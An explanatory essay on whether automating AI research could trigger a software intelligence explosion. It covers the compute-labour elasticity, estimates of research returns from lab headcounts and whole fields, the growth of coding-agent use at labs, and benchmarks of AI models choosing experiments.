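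Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that, with an elasticity of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of only about 30. If labour and compute start out equally important, the speed-up from multiplying labour by x is (½ + ½x^−0.2)^−5. As x grows, the second term in the bracket shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 2^5, or 32.

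Near such a ceiling, the size of the human workforce has little effect on the speed-up. With Aschenbrenner's 100 million AI researchers, this formula gives a speed-up of about 22 for a lab with 300 human researchers and about 18 for a lab with 3,000. If the elasticity were well above 1, the smaller lab's speed-up would be almost ten times the larger lab's, before allowing for duplicated work.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the labs used much more of it per employee. Their baseline estimate of the elasticity is 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

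In the alternative model, labs need experiments close in size to their largest training runs. Those runs have grown so fast that the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even as each unit of compute got cheaper. The estimated elasticity in this model is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large-scale experiments.

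The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute at each lab, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the alternative model, this implies that the number of large experiments a lab could run never changed. The regression also holds training compute fixed, so the result depends entirely on how headcount changed with relative prices.

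The quality of the headcounts is therefore crucial. They come from PitchBook, a commercial data provider, and don't separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu note that their results are unbiased only if researchers stayed a constant share of staff. If that share fell, the headcounts overstate the growth of research labour, and the baseline estimate of 2.58 is probably too low. The effect on the alternative estimate is harder to predict. Both models also treat all labour as alike, although automated researchers might be far faster and more skilled than the people in the data.

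Greenblatt argues against a low ceiling by imagining another lab. It has OpenAI's resources, but its staff think ten times more slowly, and its best researcher is only about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He thinks this lab might progress about ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If so, it would be a strange coincidence for better labour to stop helping at exactly the level of today's researchers. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if researchers were ten times slower.

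A defender of the ceiling can reply that the slow lab would have more chips than its staff could use, whereas real researchers keep asking for more compute. This suggests that today's labs are already closer to the point where chips limit progress. But the slow lab could use its spare chips to search automatically through possible model designs, so it would probably want more compute too. Greenblatt's argument makes it hard to believe that extra labour would achieve nothing, but it relies on a guess about an imaginary company and can't establish whether the speed-up would be fivefold or fiftyfold.

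Better evidence would have to come from inside the labs. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they achieve. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, data, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers. Economists could then use a measured figure for each lab and year instead of assuming that research compute is always a third of training compute.

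## Why does the growth of the workforce matter more than its size for an intelligence explosion?

The size of the human workforce affects how much faster research becomes when AI takes it over. After that, better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, who then improve the software further. But improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If the added research capacity outweighs this growing difficulty, progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of hardware, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. Otherwise, progress slows again after the initial jump.

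Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), illustrate this with a single AI researcher who writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings last two, three and four and a half months, because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles. If each doubling instead takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. The intervals shrink so quickly that, in theory, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

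The returns to research, r, determine which of these happens. r is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. Each time software doubles, the AI workforce also doubles, but the cumulative effort needed for the next doubling grows by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

At r = 1, the doublings all take the same time. At r = 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, so if the first takes a month, software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. At r = 3, each takes 63% as long as the last, so after a first doubling of a month, the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall eventually, because there must be some physical limit to what software can do on fixed hardware, but they see no reason for that limit to be just above human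 level.

### Why the size cancels out

Forecasters can estimate r today by comparing software progress with the growth of human research effort. Suppose a lab's workforce has always doubled every year. Each year's researchers then do as much work as all their predecessors combined, so cumulative effort also doubles every year. If software doubles twice a year, r is 2. Under steady growth, the general formula is:

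r ≈ software doublings per year ÷ doublings of research effort per year

The table shows what happens if one analyst counts three times as many researchers as another in every year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, narrow definition | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Cumulative years of work, narrow definition | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Researchers, broad definition | 300 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
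| Cumulative years of work, broad definition | 600 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 4,800 |

Both analysts find that effort doubles once a year, so they get the same r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of effort. A headcount error affects r only if the error, as a proportion of staff, changes over time. Revelio overcounted OpenAI's staff by a smaller proportion as the company grew, so its figures show staff growing 1.6-fold a year instead of 2.1-fold. If software doubles twice a year, that raises the estimate of r from 1.9 to 2.9.

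The formula also fails when growth suddenly changes. If the narrow count had jumped from 100 to 400 in the second year, annual effort would have quadrupled but cumulative effort would only have tripled, from 200 to 600. An analyst who used the annual figures would underestimate r.

### What headcounts imply about r

Aschenbrenner's figures give an r of 2. He puts algorithmic progress at half an order of magnitude a year, or 100-fold over four years, and thinks research effort at a leading lab may have grown tenfold in that time. Efficiency therefore grew by two orders of magnitude while effort grew by one. His "10s to 100s" of people could also mean fourfold growth, which would give an r of 3.3, or 20-fold growth, which would give 1.5. An r of 1 would require the workforce to have grown 100-fold. If later hires were less able than earlier ones, effective research effort grew less than headcount,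 and r would be higher.

Eth and Davidson estimate slightly faster software progress. They cite halving times of eight months for training compute and about four months for the cost of running a model at a given level of performance. The training figure leaves out improvements made after the main training run, while the fall in running costs partly reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins, so they use the midpoint of six months. The table below combines all three doubling times with staff growth at OpenAI and Anthropic. It is only an illustration, because it uses total headcount in place of the number of frontier researchers.

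| Staff growth a year | r if software doubles every 8 months | Every 6 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7x (OpenAI, 2025 estimate) | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 2.1x (OpenAI, late 2023 to early 2026) | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.8 |
| 2.7x (Anthropic, end of 2024 to September 2026) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 3x (Anthropic, 2025 estimate) | 0.9 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

Most of these values are above 1, but using total staff as a stand-in for frontier researchers makes a large difference. If Anthropic's frontier researchers grew only about twofold a year while its total staff grew 2.7-fold, the six-month figure rises from 1.4 to about 2. The two growth rates are also mismatched, because software progress draws on ideas from the whole field, and a lab that hires from its rivals grows without adding anyone to the field. The eight-month training estimate covers 2012 to 2023, before most of the hiring in the table.

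### Estimates from whole fields

Epoch AI avoided the problem of labs hiring from each other by estimating r for whole fields, using the number of researchers in each field to measure effort. Eth and Davidson put most weight on the result for computer vision. Image-recognition algorithms doubled in efficiency about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and Epoch AI's central estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best allocation of limited resources), 1.6 for how efficiently reinforcement learning uses data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. Epoch AI's preliminary work on language models suggested an r at least as high as for vision.

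Eth and Davidson also made a rough calculation for algorithms in general. Median efficiency on large problems improved by 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. They are right to warn against giving this estimate much weight, since few programmers work on inventing algorithms.

The vision estimate is the best supported, but its range still spans the threshold. It could also be wrong if the average quality of researchers changed as the field grew. And it measures the resources needed to train a system, while the feedback loop in the one-paper-a-month example depends on the resources needed to run one.

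### How much credit belongs to compute

Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is about 1 to 4. This is higher than the vision estimate because better training multiplies the gains from fine-tuning and scaffolding, which could double r, and because efficiency figures miss new capabilities, which might double it again. Their guess falls to about 0.5 to 2 if hardware stops growing.

They make this cut because the historical data come from a period when computing power was growing fast. More chips allowed more and larger experiments, and each new scale may have made new discoveries easy. Dividing software progress by the growth in headcount attributes the resulting progress entirely to researchers. On the other hand, more efficient software means experiments need less computing power, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn much from small experiments. OpenAI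 predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power.

Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of research effort as an average of the growth in people, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, weighted by each input's share of research spending. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth of OpenAI's compute spending at threefold a year, compared with about 2.1-fold for its staff. If people account for a third of research spending and experiment compute for the rest, research effort grows about 2.7-fold a year, and r falls from 1.9 to 1.4. r would fall further if chips are getting cheaper, because compute would then be growing faster than spending on it.

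An r of 1.4 in this calculation does not guarantee an explosion. If extra AI labour increases only the labour input, which accounts for a third of research effort, the effective r on fixed hardware is a third of 1.4, or about 0.5. If software improvements also reduce the compute needed per experiment at the same rate as they increase AI labour, the effective r is 1.4 again. Both figures assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. So even with perfect headcounts, whether an explosion follows would depend on how many more experiments software improvements allow on the same chips.

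Cunningham and colleagues' own estimate of r, from September 2026, is about 1, because they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They also cite an Epoch AI estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year once training after the main run is included. That would make r 2.1, or lower if research effort has also started growing faster.

They measure software by the compute it saves in training, so their threshold for acceleration depends on r, on how much those savings improve the next model, and on how much a better model increases research effort. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7. With an r of 1, acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15%.

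Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that engineers' productivity rises 9% with each point Claude gains, which is below the 15% threshold. They base this on a survey in which Anthropic engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, and on Claude's 16-point gain since February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI raised productivity. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But using another published rate of algorithmic progress gives an r of 2.1, which would lower the threshold to about 7% and reverse the conclusion.

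### Headcount growth in Forethought's calculator

Automating AI research could make software progress much faster even without an explosion. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* estimates the effect when r is below 1 and compute keeps growing exponentially. Its inputs include gL, the annual growth rate of human AI researchers before automation, but not the size of the workforce. After automation, the calculator replaces gL with γ × gC, where gC is the growth rate of compute and γ describes how strongly extra training compute raises a researcher's productivity. Another input, α, is labour's share of software research, which determines how much the faster growth of researchers matters.

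A higher gL means the human workforce was already growing faster, so the speed-up is smaller. Suppose labour and compute each account for half of research effort, compute triples each year, and the effective AI workforce grows 5.2-fold a year. These inputs are illustrative, not Davidson's.

| | Human staff grew 1.7x a year | Human staff grew 3x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of research effort before automation | 2.3x a year | 3x a year |
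| Growth of research effort after automation | 3.9x a year | 3.9x a year |
| Speed-up from faster growth alone | 1.7 | 1.25 |
| Speed-up with feedback, if r is 0.5 | 3.4 | 2.5 |

The last row includes the effect of AI improving AI, which multiplies the speed-up by 1/(1 − r). This factor is 2 when r is 0.5 and 5 when r is 0.8. A forecaster who estimates r from headcounts uses gL twice, so slower past growth increases the speed-up both by lowering the human baseline and by raising the estimated r. Davidson's own inputs gave a speed-up of 3.3 for software, or about 2.1 for AI progress as a whole if software accounts for half of it.

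### Work that headcounts miss

These calculations became harder in 2026 because AI agents do a growing share of the labs' research but aren't included in the headcount. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson valued OpenAI researchers' use of agents at the prices outside customers pay, and fitted trends whose growth rate could change at breakpoints. The title gives the most recent rate, published in October. Doubling every month for a year would be a 4,096-fold increase, while OpenAI's staff roughly doubles in a year.

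According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher was already using more than $600 worth of agents a day by mid-August, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, put the bill for the heaviest users at up to $23,000 a day in November. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including some people who manage projects or build infrastructure, so its figures cover more than just frontier researchers.

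Agents could greatly change the estimate of r even if they account for a small share of research spending. Suppose they make up 10% of OpenAI's research spending and their use doubles every month. They would add 1.2 doublings a year to research effort, and the estimate of r in the OpenAI example would fall from 1.4 to about 0.8, even if research had become no harder. This estimate would be too low because the formula assumes steady growth, and cumulative effort takes time to catch up with such a sudden change. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to agents, so outsiders can't correct for this.

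Spending on agents is also a poor measure of the research labour they add. A new model may use more tokens for the same task, or cost more per token. The median researcher's daily use stayed at around $150 from June into July, then climbed to about $600 by late August. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, guesses that staff had just gained access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. But higher prices can't explain most of the rise, because the agents also ran for much longer. Before June their total running time was less than the research staff's working time, and by mid-August it was 3.1 times as long.

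Some of those hours produced nothing useful. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October, agents working without help finished 46% of research tasks that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A lab pays for failed attempts too, and a person may have to find out what went wrong.

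Successful work can also have little effect on overall progress if people remain the bottleneck elsewhere. OpenAI found that agents spent only a minimal share of their output on high-level planning, and it expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up research and recombining the results could limit progress even with millions of virtual researchers.

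### When AI chooses better experiments

Spending can understate what agents contribute as well as overstate it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested chose what to try and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent, the same in every run, wrote the code. Each run could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same job with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard.

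Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). If a human expert needed 40 hours to reach a given score, a model with twice the expert's efficiency would need 20. Agents also did far more research per dollar than experts on these tasks. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

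The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how much compute they used, doubled only every 14.6 months and did not accelerate. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trends than in any one model's score, because results varied widely between tasks.

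The tasks were also easier to score than most frontier research, and nobody had to choose which problem was worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by roughly half, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature, but none of the human experts' submissions did either, so this is weak evidence that the models are less inventive than people.

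Better choice of experiments matters for r because it gets more progress from the same chips, an effect that counts of people and agents don't capture. Jaffe and Sherburn added this effect to Cunningham and colleagues' model, assuming that the recent trend also holds for frontier research. In the modeled lab, when research was fully automated, acceleration was self-sustaining across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the value of a more capable AI researcher. When a third of research spending still went to people, acceleration was self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Experiments used most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so a lab that still spends like that would probably fall short of self-sustaining acceleration.
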